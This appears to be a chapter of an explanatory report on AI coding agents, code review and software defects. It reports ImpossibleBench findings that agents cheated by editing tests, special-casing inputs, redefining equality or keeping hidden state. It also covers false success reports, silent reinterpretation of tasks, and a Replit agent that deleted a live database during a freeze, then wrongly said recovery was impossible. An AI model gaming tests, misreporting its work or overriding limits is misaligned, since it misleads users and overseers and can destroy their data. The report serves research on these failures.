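The agent that changed the date format had a legitimate reason to edit a test. An agent may also edit a test because its code fails that test. In both cases, the reviewer sees a new expected result and a passing test suite.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this by setting tasks that no agent could complete legitimately. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. One version of each task had a single wrong expected result, and the other had two tests that required different results from the same input. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had broken these instructions,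 so the researchers called the pass rate the cheating rate.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong result. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

The agents used four methods:

- Editing the tests. Claude models did this in most of the cases where they passed.
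- Special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test's input. If a test wrongly requires that 7 is not a prime number, the line `if x == 7: return False` will satisfy it.
- Redefining what "equal" means. GPT-5 once replaced an error code with an object that counted as equal to any text, so that it matched two different expected values.
- Keeping a hidden record, such as a count of calls, in order to return different answers to the same question.

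The second and third methods leave the tests untouched, so a reviewer who checks only for edited tests will miss them. Both methods also put faults into the product. Any later code that compares GPT-5's error code with a piece of text will find a match, whatever the text is.

A high cheating rate does not always mean faulty code, though. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a wrong assertion, which made the test correct again. The model disobeyed an explicit instruction, but the edit would not have harmed a user. The rates also do not apply to ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass the tests by doing the task.

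The cheating rate depended heavily on the set-up. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on puzzles with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the equivalent SWE-bench tasks. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a formal way to hand a faulty task to a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

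Asking a model not to cheat can have little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from a 2025 METR test in which a model exploited the scoring in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%.

Later models still do this. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published report on the model's tests and risks), gives results from the company's own impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview exploited the tests in 37.5% of cases, or 20.0% when instructed not to, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These problems differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the rates are not comparable with that benchmark's. Not all newer models are improving. According to Rogero,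 METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

### False reports of completion

Agents usually finish with a message about what they did and whether it worked, and a user who has not read the code may have little other information. Transluce, a research organisation, searched records of real coding sessions for false claims of success, which it calls overselling, and for actions that weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential. Rogero's survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, but this finding is Transluce's own.

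A report can also be false because the agent changed the task without telling the user. *Reward Hacking*, from the same set of notes on Mythos Preview, lists silently reinterpreting a problem and fabricating input data among the behaviours Anthropic observed. The final message may then describe a working solution to a problem the user did not pose.

In a more encouraging test, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company gave the model a dataset and existing analysis code, with a flaw in one or the other, such as code that turned broken measurements into zeros. Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time. But these flaws were in other people's work, and the test did not cover the model's reports on its own work. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 sounded certain of answers it doubted surprisingly often.

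### Error, shortcut or deception

The words "Formatting only" don't show why the agent wrote them. The simplest explanation is that it made a mistake because it never looked for other uses of `format_date` and didn't know about the reminders. A log of the files it opened and the searches it ran could support this explanation. Without evidence of anything more, it is safest to call the description an error.

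A reward-driven shortcut is behaviour that training has strengthened because it scores well, even though it doesn't do what the user wanted. A line of code that handles only the tested input is strong evidence that an agent was trying to pass the test rather than solve the problem, and so is a drop in the behaviour when researchers hide the tests. But to show that training strengthened the behaviour, researchers have to compare versions of a model. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed.

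A shortcut is not necessarily an attempt to fool the user. In another study that Rogero cites, models gave an explicit rationale in their written reasoning in 72% of such cases, and often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Establishing deliberate deception requires evidence that the model internally represented a statement as false and made it to mislead someone. The finished code cannot provide that evidence, but the model's written reasoning sometimes comes close. During training, one OpenAI model wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." This shows that the model was knowingly evading a check, although its target was an automatic grader and not a person.

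Plausible explanations are harder to classify. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Claude followed the test and justified the change as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with a tool that translates it into short phrases. In an expense audit, Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice, and it wrote in its visible reasoning that it would add a note about the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report contained the doubled total and no note. This suggests that the model took a shortcut, and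 it had at least recognised the problem it failed to report.

In another case, Opus 5 worked around a block on deleting rows from a live database. The tool's output indicated that, just before acting, the model represented the user as having approved the deletion, though the user had not. If that reading is right, the model was acting on a false belief, and a later claim that it had permission would be a mistake rather than a lie. Such readings are tentative. Anthropic took them from an early version of the model, mostly from transcripts its monitors had already flagged, so they do not show how often either behaviour occurs.

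Shortcuts and deception may also be connected in training. CyberScoop reported on a November 2025 Anthropic study in which a model taught to cheat on coding exercises became less honest in other areas. That finding does not establish why any particular edit was misleading. Showing that the agent meant to mislead in the invoice change would require something like a log in which it opened the reminder code, noted that the new format would break it, and still wrote "Formatting only" to get the change approved.

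## Why human and AI reviewers miss defects

An accurate description would have removed one false clue from the invoice change, but the reviewer would still have had to think to search for other uses of `format_date`. Code review relies on somebody noticing a fault by reading. How often that happens depends on how much code reviewers have to read, how fast they read and how well they understand it. AI tools affect all three, and they now also do much of the reviewing.

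### How many defects reviewers find

Researchers measure how well review catches defects either by planting known defects in the code or by comparing the defects a review found with those found later. The second method overstates the share that review catches, because it leaves out defects that nobody has found.

*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that inspections and reviews found a median of 30% of defects and a mean of 34%, with results ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an IBM system near the top of that range, where inspection found 82% of all the defects that anyone found in the released product. The formal inspection that Fagan described at IBM in 1976 had separate stages for planning, preparation, inspection and follow-up, whereas today a reviewer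 usually just reads the pull request.

Reading speed seems to have a large effect on how many defects reviewers miss. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, analysed logs from 35 industrial projects in which developers recorded their hours and every defect they removed. In two of the organisations, developers reviewed their own code before colleagues reviewed it.

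| Organisation | Reviewer | Lines read per hour | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (avionics) | Author | 709 | 14% |
| A (avionics) | Colleagues | 214 | 68% |
| B (business software) | Author | 332 | 25% |
| B (business software) | Colleagues | 64 | 65% |

The 14% in the first row came entirely from a static analysis tool, a program that scans code for known bad patterns. The authors who read 709 lines an hour found essentially nothing themselves. But the slower reviewers were also new to the code, so the table can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of having a new reader. Colleagues at organisation A read three times as fast as those at B and found slightly more. Reading 1,000 lines takes about 85 minutes at the fastest rate in the table and nearly 16 hours at the slowest.

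Most of what reviewers find would not have caused a failure. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects caught in review don't affect what the code does now but make it harder to change later. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing that coding agents should replace human inspection, cites Microsoft researchers who concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. The harshest findings support the paper's argument, however. *Towards Automating Code Review Activities* (2021) lists three studies that found reviewed code less likely to introduce bugs than unreviewed code. Teams that review carefully may also test carefully, which could explain part of that difference.

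### Large changes and late files

Google's engineering guidance, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), is that 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. The same paper cites several studies in which reviewers did better on smaller changes. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a comparison between 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect and 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, while reviews covering more directories were less likely to.

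Attention also fades within a single review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants to review a change of five short files, with one fault hidden in the first file and another in the last. They swapped these two files for half the participants. One of the faults resembled the forgotten zero in the help-desk function. A comment said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a discount, but the code gave it only to levels above 2. The odds of finding this fault were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers would find it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the fifth.

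The file's position made no difference to whether reviewers found the other fault, a missing `break` statement that caused the program to add a second shipping surcharge to British orders. Some faults may be easy to notice wherever they appear. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully reviewers read it.

### More code for each reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

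The company's pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by moving review to AI tools.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
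| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentage did, because total volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, about 11 had no human review. It now handles 310, and about 99 of them have none.

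Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. But by the end of the study about 90% of pull requests carried the label, so the general decline in review mostly affected AI-written code.

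Measured rates of human review in public projects depend heavily on which projects researchers count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, and agents had written 72% of the review comments. The share that no person read could be lower than 61%, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace, or higher, because some of the other 39% may have had reviews only from agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. About 80% of their pull requests without traceable AI use had a review by a person other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests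 that a few prolific people account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request.

### What reverts can and cannot measure

Human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, without the usual warning signs. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after AI-written changes were merged, the developers who submitted them were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

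Code quality may really have held steady. AI reviewers could have caught the defects people no longer looked for, and newer models introduced during the study may have made fewer mistakes. If the company had started merging a lot of obviously broken code, engineers would have had to undo much of it.

But reverts are a poor measure of hidden defects. Like Google's rollbacks, they count only faults that somebody has noticed. Engineers must also trace the fault to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of fixing it. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes and the share with a hidden defect rises from 2% to 3%, which adds 100 defects. If engineers notice one in ten of these during the study and revert half of those, the count rises by five reverts, or 0.05% of all changes, which is too small to see in a chart.

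He and colleagues estimated that, at the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records from the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes cleared a backlog of old faults or repaired new ones in AI-written code. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability. The data make a collapse in quality unlikely, but would look much the same if hidden defects had become 50% more common. Finding out whether unreviewed changes need more repair later would require studies that follow merged code over time.

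### Trust in code that reads well

Tidy code from a person is some evidence of careful thought, since the same programmer chose the names and worked out the logic. Tidiness is weaker evidence in AI-generated code because a language model writes tidy code even when the logic is wrong. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reported a survey in which technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's, praising its structure, consistent style and few obvious bugs. Most teams said they often shipped it without checking it line by line. Respondents also reported critical problems in running systems at nearly twice the level for peer-reviewed human code. These results are self-reported, and New Relic, which ran the survey, sells monitoring software.

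In a 2022 study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave some participants an assistant based on an early Codex model. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The model is long obsolete, so the study is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is now.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code, so the results depend less on the quality of the model. Developers often trusted suggestions such as MD5, an outdated way of scrambling data that attackers can defeat, and failed to check the output properly. Security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code, so at least some of them could recognise the problem when they looked for it.

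These experiments show that people accept bad code from an AI system, but they don't show that fluent writing is the reason. People might accept it because they are busy or lack the knowledge to object. A direct test would put the same fault into polished and clumsy versions of a change and compare how often reviewers find it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier research has not explained how reviewers decide whether they trust an AI-written pull request enough to approve it.

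### Understanding lost when someone else writes the code

A programmer who writes a function by hand learns how the code behaves by making mistakes and seeing it fail. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when an assistant removes some of that work. They asked 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o for help or for the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

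In Shen and Tamkin's study, average scores were 50% with AI and 67% without, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. Their paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which are closest to what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average.

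Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers who delegated all the coding averaged 39%. Two others also had the AI write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are too small to establish that asking questions raised the scores, and the more curious developers may have learned more however they used the assistant.

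Shen and Tamkin studied people who were learning a library, while *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understood their own finished programs. Fifty-four computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students then answered questions about their programs, such as which functions the code contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

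The agent group built the game faster and more accurately but understood it much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When both groups then had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group did little better than the other group, despite starting from better code. Some students said they felt no need to read the agent's edits because they could see the game working in the preview, much as in vibe coding.

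Agent users who accepted edits one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let further edits go through automatically. But the first group already knew more about web programming, and each group had only six or seven people. Even the first group scored below the average of students who had written the code themselves.

Both experiments support the claim that delegating work to AI weakens understanding. Weaker understanding plausibly leads to missed defects, but only the debugging questions support this. Neither experiment asked participants to find a hidden defect in a pull request, and both used short tasks and models that are now old.

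### When a second reviewer makes the same mistakes

An AI reviewer can read every change and doesn't get tired by the fifth file. How much it adds to a human review depends on whether it finds the defects that the person misses. If the first reviewer misses a share m of defects, and the second misses a share s of the ones that got past the first, then the share that gets past both is

m × s

Suppose two reviewers check the same code, which has 100 defects, and each misses 30. If their errors are independent, the second misses 30% of the 30 defects the first missed, so 9 get past both. If they tend to overlook the same things, the second might miss 80% of those 30, so 24 get past both. The second reviewer then catches only 6 of the defects the first missed, instead of 21. Each reviewer's detection rate is 70% in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

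In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues show how a person's errors can come to match an AI system's. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers review them. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the issues. Others started with a GPT-4 review that had already identified 42% on average, and they also found a median of 50%. If a person and GPT-4 had missed issues independently, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58).

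The 71% is only a rough benchmark, since it mixes a median with an average and some issues are hard for everyone. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and mostly commented on the lines it had marked, which helps explain the shortfall. One serious bug GPT-4 overlooked made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Starting from GPT-4's review did not save the developers time.

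A better AI reviewer would help. In a third version of the experiment, Tufano and colleagues supplied reviews that they had secretly written to include every planted issue, and the developers usually reported all of them. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls starting from an AI review counterproductive, but this overstates the results, since doing so left detection unchanged. Most of the planted issues also concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own comments, which keeps the person's errors more independent of the AI's.

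A model that reviews another model's code is likely to share some of its errors. The two may have learned from much of the same public code, including its common mistakes. They also work from the same incomplete request, and if the reviewer reads a false description written by the author, it may accept it, as a person might. Using a model from another company and withholding the author's explanation at first should reduce the overlap but won't remove it. A team can measure what remains by planting known faults in its code and counting how many both models miss.

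Anthropic estimates that a Claude review would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which is one of the few figures from real use. Those bugs had already passed the checks in place at the time, so they are exactly the kind a second reviewer needs to catch. Claude would have missed about two thirds of them, which implies that s is about two thirds. However, the company was judging its own product in hindsight, and bugs that cause incidents may be easier or harder to spot than others. The software company studied by He and colleagues provides more independent evidence. AI review spread there without a rise in the share of reverts, but a revert count would miss many of the defects that matter here. They also note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

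### Tests written by the author of the code

A test finds a fault only if its author chooses an input that triggers the fault and also knows the correct result. An agent that has misunderstood a request can fail on both counts. In the help-desk example, it might decide that a setting of 0 means "no limit" and write this test:

```python
def test_zero_means_no_limit():
    assert recent(["a", "b", "c"], 0) == ["a", "b", "c"]
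```

The test uses the right input but expects the wrong output, so the faulty function passes. A reviewer who sees the test may conclude that someone considered zero and chose this behaviour. Correcting the function later makes the test fail, and an agent that has to keep all the tests passing might restore the fault.

The chance that a test suite catches a fault is the chance that it includes an input that triggers the fault, multiplied by the chance that the test then expects the right result. In an invented example, a function fails when its input is zero. An independent tester who tries zero half the time and expects the right result in 90% of those cases catches the fault 45% of the time. If the agent that wrote the function tries zero 20% of the time and expects the right result in half of those cases, the two weaknesses compound, and it catches the fault 10% of the time.

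Writing the tests from the request before any code exists, or having a person or model that has not seen the code write them, removes one source of shared error. An ambiguous request can still mislead the author of the code and the author of the tests in the same way. A person who knows what customers want can check for this by reading a plain list of inputs and expected results instead of code. An engineer may not notice that `messages[-n:]` returns every message when `n` is 0, but a support manager who sees "setting 0: publish the whole conversation" is likely to object.

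## What changes when agents also merge, deploy and repair

Some teams let an agent continue past the pull request and also merge the change, deploy it, convert stored data to fit the new version and repair the service when something breaks. Each step the agent takes over removes a point where a person might have noticed a mistake. For example, a support manager who objects to "publish the whole conversation" can prevent harm only if the release waits for an answer. Because the agent acts on live systems, it can also do damage without writing any faulty code.

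A defect in agent-written code is a fault in a program, like the faulty slice in `recent`. A wrong action is something an agent does with its tools, such as deleting a table of customer records, and it can happen even if all the code the agent wrote is correct. A failure of ordinary automation involves no language model, as when a nightly script restarts the servers in the middle of a sale because somebody scheduled it months ago. A headline about an "AI outage" could refer to any of these, but they need different remedies. Better tests can help catch a faulty slice, but they will not stop an agent from deleting a table, which calls for tighter permissions.

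### The check that each step removes

| Step the agent takes over | Check that a person no longer makes |
|---|---|
| Editing | The programmer thinks about each line while writing it |
| Testing | Someone other than the code's author chooses the inputs and the right answers |
| Merging | A reviewer can refuse the change or ask why it is needed |
| Deployment | An engineer chooses the moment, watches the first users and can stop |
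| Data migration | An administrator inspects some converted records and confirms that a backup exists |
| Incident repair | An engineer works out the cause before changing anything |

Some of these checks depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer may delay a deployment because an important customer has a product launch that afternoon. An agent can do the same only if the launch is recorded somewhere it can read.

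Data migration means rewriting stored data to suit a new version of a program. Suppose the help-desk company has 40,000 customers, and 10,000 of them have left the number of messages blank, so their pages show five. An agent tidies the database by making the setting a required number and filling each blank with 0. The migration passes its tests, which check that no blanks remain. But `recent` returns every message when the number is zero. If one administrator in 1,000 had already entered 0, the migration raises the number of pages exposing conversations from about 40 to more than 10,000. An administrator who opened a few of the converted pages would probably have noticed.

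An agent that repairs incidents in response to alerts can clear an alert without removing the fault. For example, if a service crashes on badly formed dates, an agent might catch the error and substitute today's date. The crashes stop and the alert clears, but the service now stores wrong dates without any visible failure.

Better information would help with both steps. Spiros Xanthos, chief executive of Resolve AI, argued in IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* that most of the context an AI system needs is in live systems, not in the code. His company sells AI tools for operating such systems, but the help-desk migration supports his point, since the number of customers who left the setting blank can be found only in the live data. However, access to live systems also increases the damage a wrong action can do. Read-only access avoids much of that risk, but an agent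 needs write access to carry out a migration or a repair.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each change has a 1% chance of carrying a defect that passes every check, and the changes are independent. The chance that n changes contain at least one such defect is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is the formula for the chance that random tests expose a fault, applied to changes instead of tests. For 100 changes, it gives 63%.

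| Changes | Chance of at least one undetected defect | Average number of undetected defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 300 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

A reviewer may reasonably accept a 1% risk of a hidden defect in a single change, but nobody is asked to accept the 63% risk that 100 such changes contain at least one. More output raises the total risk unless the risk per change falls in proportion. A team whose output grew eightfold, like that of Anthropic's typical engineer, would need to cut the risk per change from 1% to about 0.125% to keep the total risk the same. If it only halved the risk per change, 800 changes would have a 98% chance of containing at least one hidden defect.

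Defects in real changes are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a rule may repeat the mistake wherever the rule applies. In an extreme case, 99 batches of 100 changes contain no defects, and every change in the next batch is defective. The average risk is still 1% per change, but the chance that any one batch contains a defect is 1%, compared with 63% if defects were independent.

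The number of hidden defects in a service at any time also depends on how long they stay hidden. If each change has a 1% chance of adding a hidden defect, a team that deploys 100 changes a week adds one a week on average. If each defect takes 20 weeks to surface, the service contains about 20 at any time. With 800 changes a week of the same quality, it contains about 160, and the team deploys another 16,000 changes before a given defect surfaces. Some of those changes may depend on the faulty code, which makes the defect harder to find and remove.

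### What determines the size of the harm

The number of defects or wrong actions is a poor guide to how much harm they cause. Permissions set an upper limit on what one action can do. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it, even if it misunderstands its task, whereas an instruction not to delete anything works only if the agent follows it.

Shared components determine how far a fault spreads. When the agent in the invoice example changed `format_date`, the payment reminders failed because they used the same function. A fault in a library that 40 products use can appear in all 40. But one correction to the library also repairs every product that installs it.

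Engineers can restore old code, but some harm is permanent, such as when strangers have read a conversation or a customer has received a payment demand. A database change can also be impossible to reverse without a backup. Once zeros have replaced the blanks in the help-desk settings, the table no longer shows which customers chose 0 and which chose nothing.

When a team decides whether to automate repair, the most important consideration is irreversible harm. Suppose a shop loses 1,000 orders for every minute of an outage. If an engineer ends an outage in 40 minutes and an agent does it in 5, the agent saves 35,000 orders each time. Even if one in 50 of its repairs goes wrong, the agent still saves orders on average unless the bad repair loses more than about 1.75 million. An unnecessary restart will not lose that many, but deleting the order history might. On these figures, the shop should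 let the agent restart servers but require a person's approval before it deletes anything.

### Replit's deleted database

The best-known wrong action by a coding agent happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and develops software in the browser. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He said the agent did this during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing.

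Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said this should never have been possible. The description of the agent's instructions, however, comes from Lemkin. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of the cause.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Someone who believed the message might have lost the records for good, so the false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

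No review of the app's code would have prevented the deletion, because it did not depend on a defect in that code. Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones automatically. An agent working on an app's code would then not have access to the customers' data, so the data's safety would no longer depend on whether the agent obeyed a freeze.

### The Amazon outages

The evidence about Amazon is much less clear. In early 2026 the company held an internal meeting about several outages. According to IT Brew, the Financial Times had seen a briefing note that listed generative AI among the contributing factors and described its safeguards as not yet fully established. Amazon spokesperson Maxine Tagay told IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI, that none involved AI-generated code, and that none involved Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business.

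The note and the reply can both be accurate. An outage can be related to AI without involving AI-written code, for example if an engineer followed bad advice from a chatbot or an agent ran the wrong command. Amazon has the full records, but it has an interest in defending its tools. The note is internal, so it is less likely to be public relations, but the quoted passage does not connect AI to a particular outage. Unless Amazon publishes more, these outages are not evidence of hidden defects in AI-written code.

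### The Claude Code faults of spring 2026

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced a month of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three separate changes. One of them contained a bug that had passed every check.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to discard the old reasoning once, but it kept discarding reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it had chosen them. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, and some reached their usage limits faster.

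The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that finishes in seconds does not include an hour of idle time unless its author thinks to simulate one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

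In its account, Anthropic does not say who or what wrote the faulty code. Claude writes most of the company's code, but that does not establish that it wrote this change. The case still shows that a defect can pass careful human and AI review.

Anthropic later gave the faulty pull requests to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the other repositories needed for context, and Opus 4.6 did not find it. This suggests the reviewer's access to related code matters, as it did for the invoice change. However, this was a single bug examined in hindsight, and Anthropic gave no count of false alarms.

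The other two changes worked as intended but made the product worse. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code did less reasoning by default, which shortened delays but lowered quality. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its messages short, after several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. An English instruction to a model can therefore act like a hidden bug in code.

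Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The cause of a failure is harder to find when several recent changes could each explain part of it.

The March bug was in a conventional program, but it led an agent to act less sensibly on its users' code. Faults in this layer between the model and the computer are common. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues classified 3,864 bugs reported in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. About 38% affected the stage at which the program calls a tool for the model, and 25% affected how commands run. In one case, Codex displayed a patch as text instead of applying it. The study covers only reported bugs that the companies had closed, so it does not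 measure how often the tools fail. Still, its findings mean that an investigator should rule out a fault in the tool before blaming the model for a wrong action.

### Hurried patches for flaws that AI found

AI systems can contribute to an outage without writing the code or taking the action that causes it. In one week of November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency all had outages. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches. The patches were meant to close security holes that AI models had discovered.

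Three people familiar with closed briefings to Congress described the same general problem, according to *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also collected each organisation's public explanations.

| Organisation | Its own explanation | Claims about AI |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Software errors | Warner's team blamed patches for flaws found by AI |
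| NSA | Planned maintenance | Warner's team blamed patches for flaws found by AI |
| Microsoft | A technical defect | Microsoft denied that AI was involved |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | None at the time | Warner knew of no evidence that AI was involved |

The explanations in the first two rows are compatible, since installing patches is a form of maintenance and a bad patch is a software error. But the link to AI comes from a senator's office and unnamed sources, and the organisations' own statements did not identify a faulty patch. Microsoft's outage came from a dormant bug in a July update. Warner's comment on the FAA, which had grounded flights nationwide, appeared in WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026).

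None of these reports says that AI wrote the patches. If Warner's team is right, AI increased the number of changes that engineers had to install in a hurry. Warner told WVTF that organisations used to find possible vulnerabilities once a week or once a month, and that AI agents now find hundreds. According to a CNBC report that Forlini cites, Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. If each patch had a 1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 41% with one patch a week and 95% with 300 patches.

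Experts disagreed about whether this amounts to mismanagement. Amit Shah, chief executive of InstaLILY AI, told Forlini it was an implementation failure, because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance saw it as a necessary phase. He said teams lack time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws during testing. He compared an outage to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He hoped the number of new flaws would peak and then fall.

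The disagreement depends largely on how likely an attack is during the delay. Suppose that two days of testing would lower the chance that a patch causes an outage from 1% to 0.2%, and that a successful attack does as much harm as 100 outages. Testing then prevents an average of 0.008 outages per patch. If the chance of an attack through the flaw is 0.1% a day, the two-day wait adds expected harm equal to 0.2 outages, so the team should install the patch at once. If the chance is 0.001% a day, the wait adds only 0.002, and the team should test first. Steinhauer's argument is therefore strong for flaws that attackers know about and can reach, but weak for most others. A team that treats hundreds of flaws as equally urgent will take unnecessary risks with some of them.

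### Porting Bun with 64 agents

Agents wrote nearly all the code in a large rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described how he used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account is not independent, but the code and its bug reports are public.

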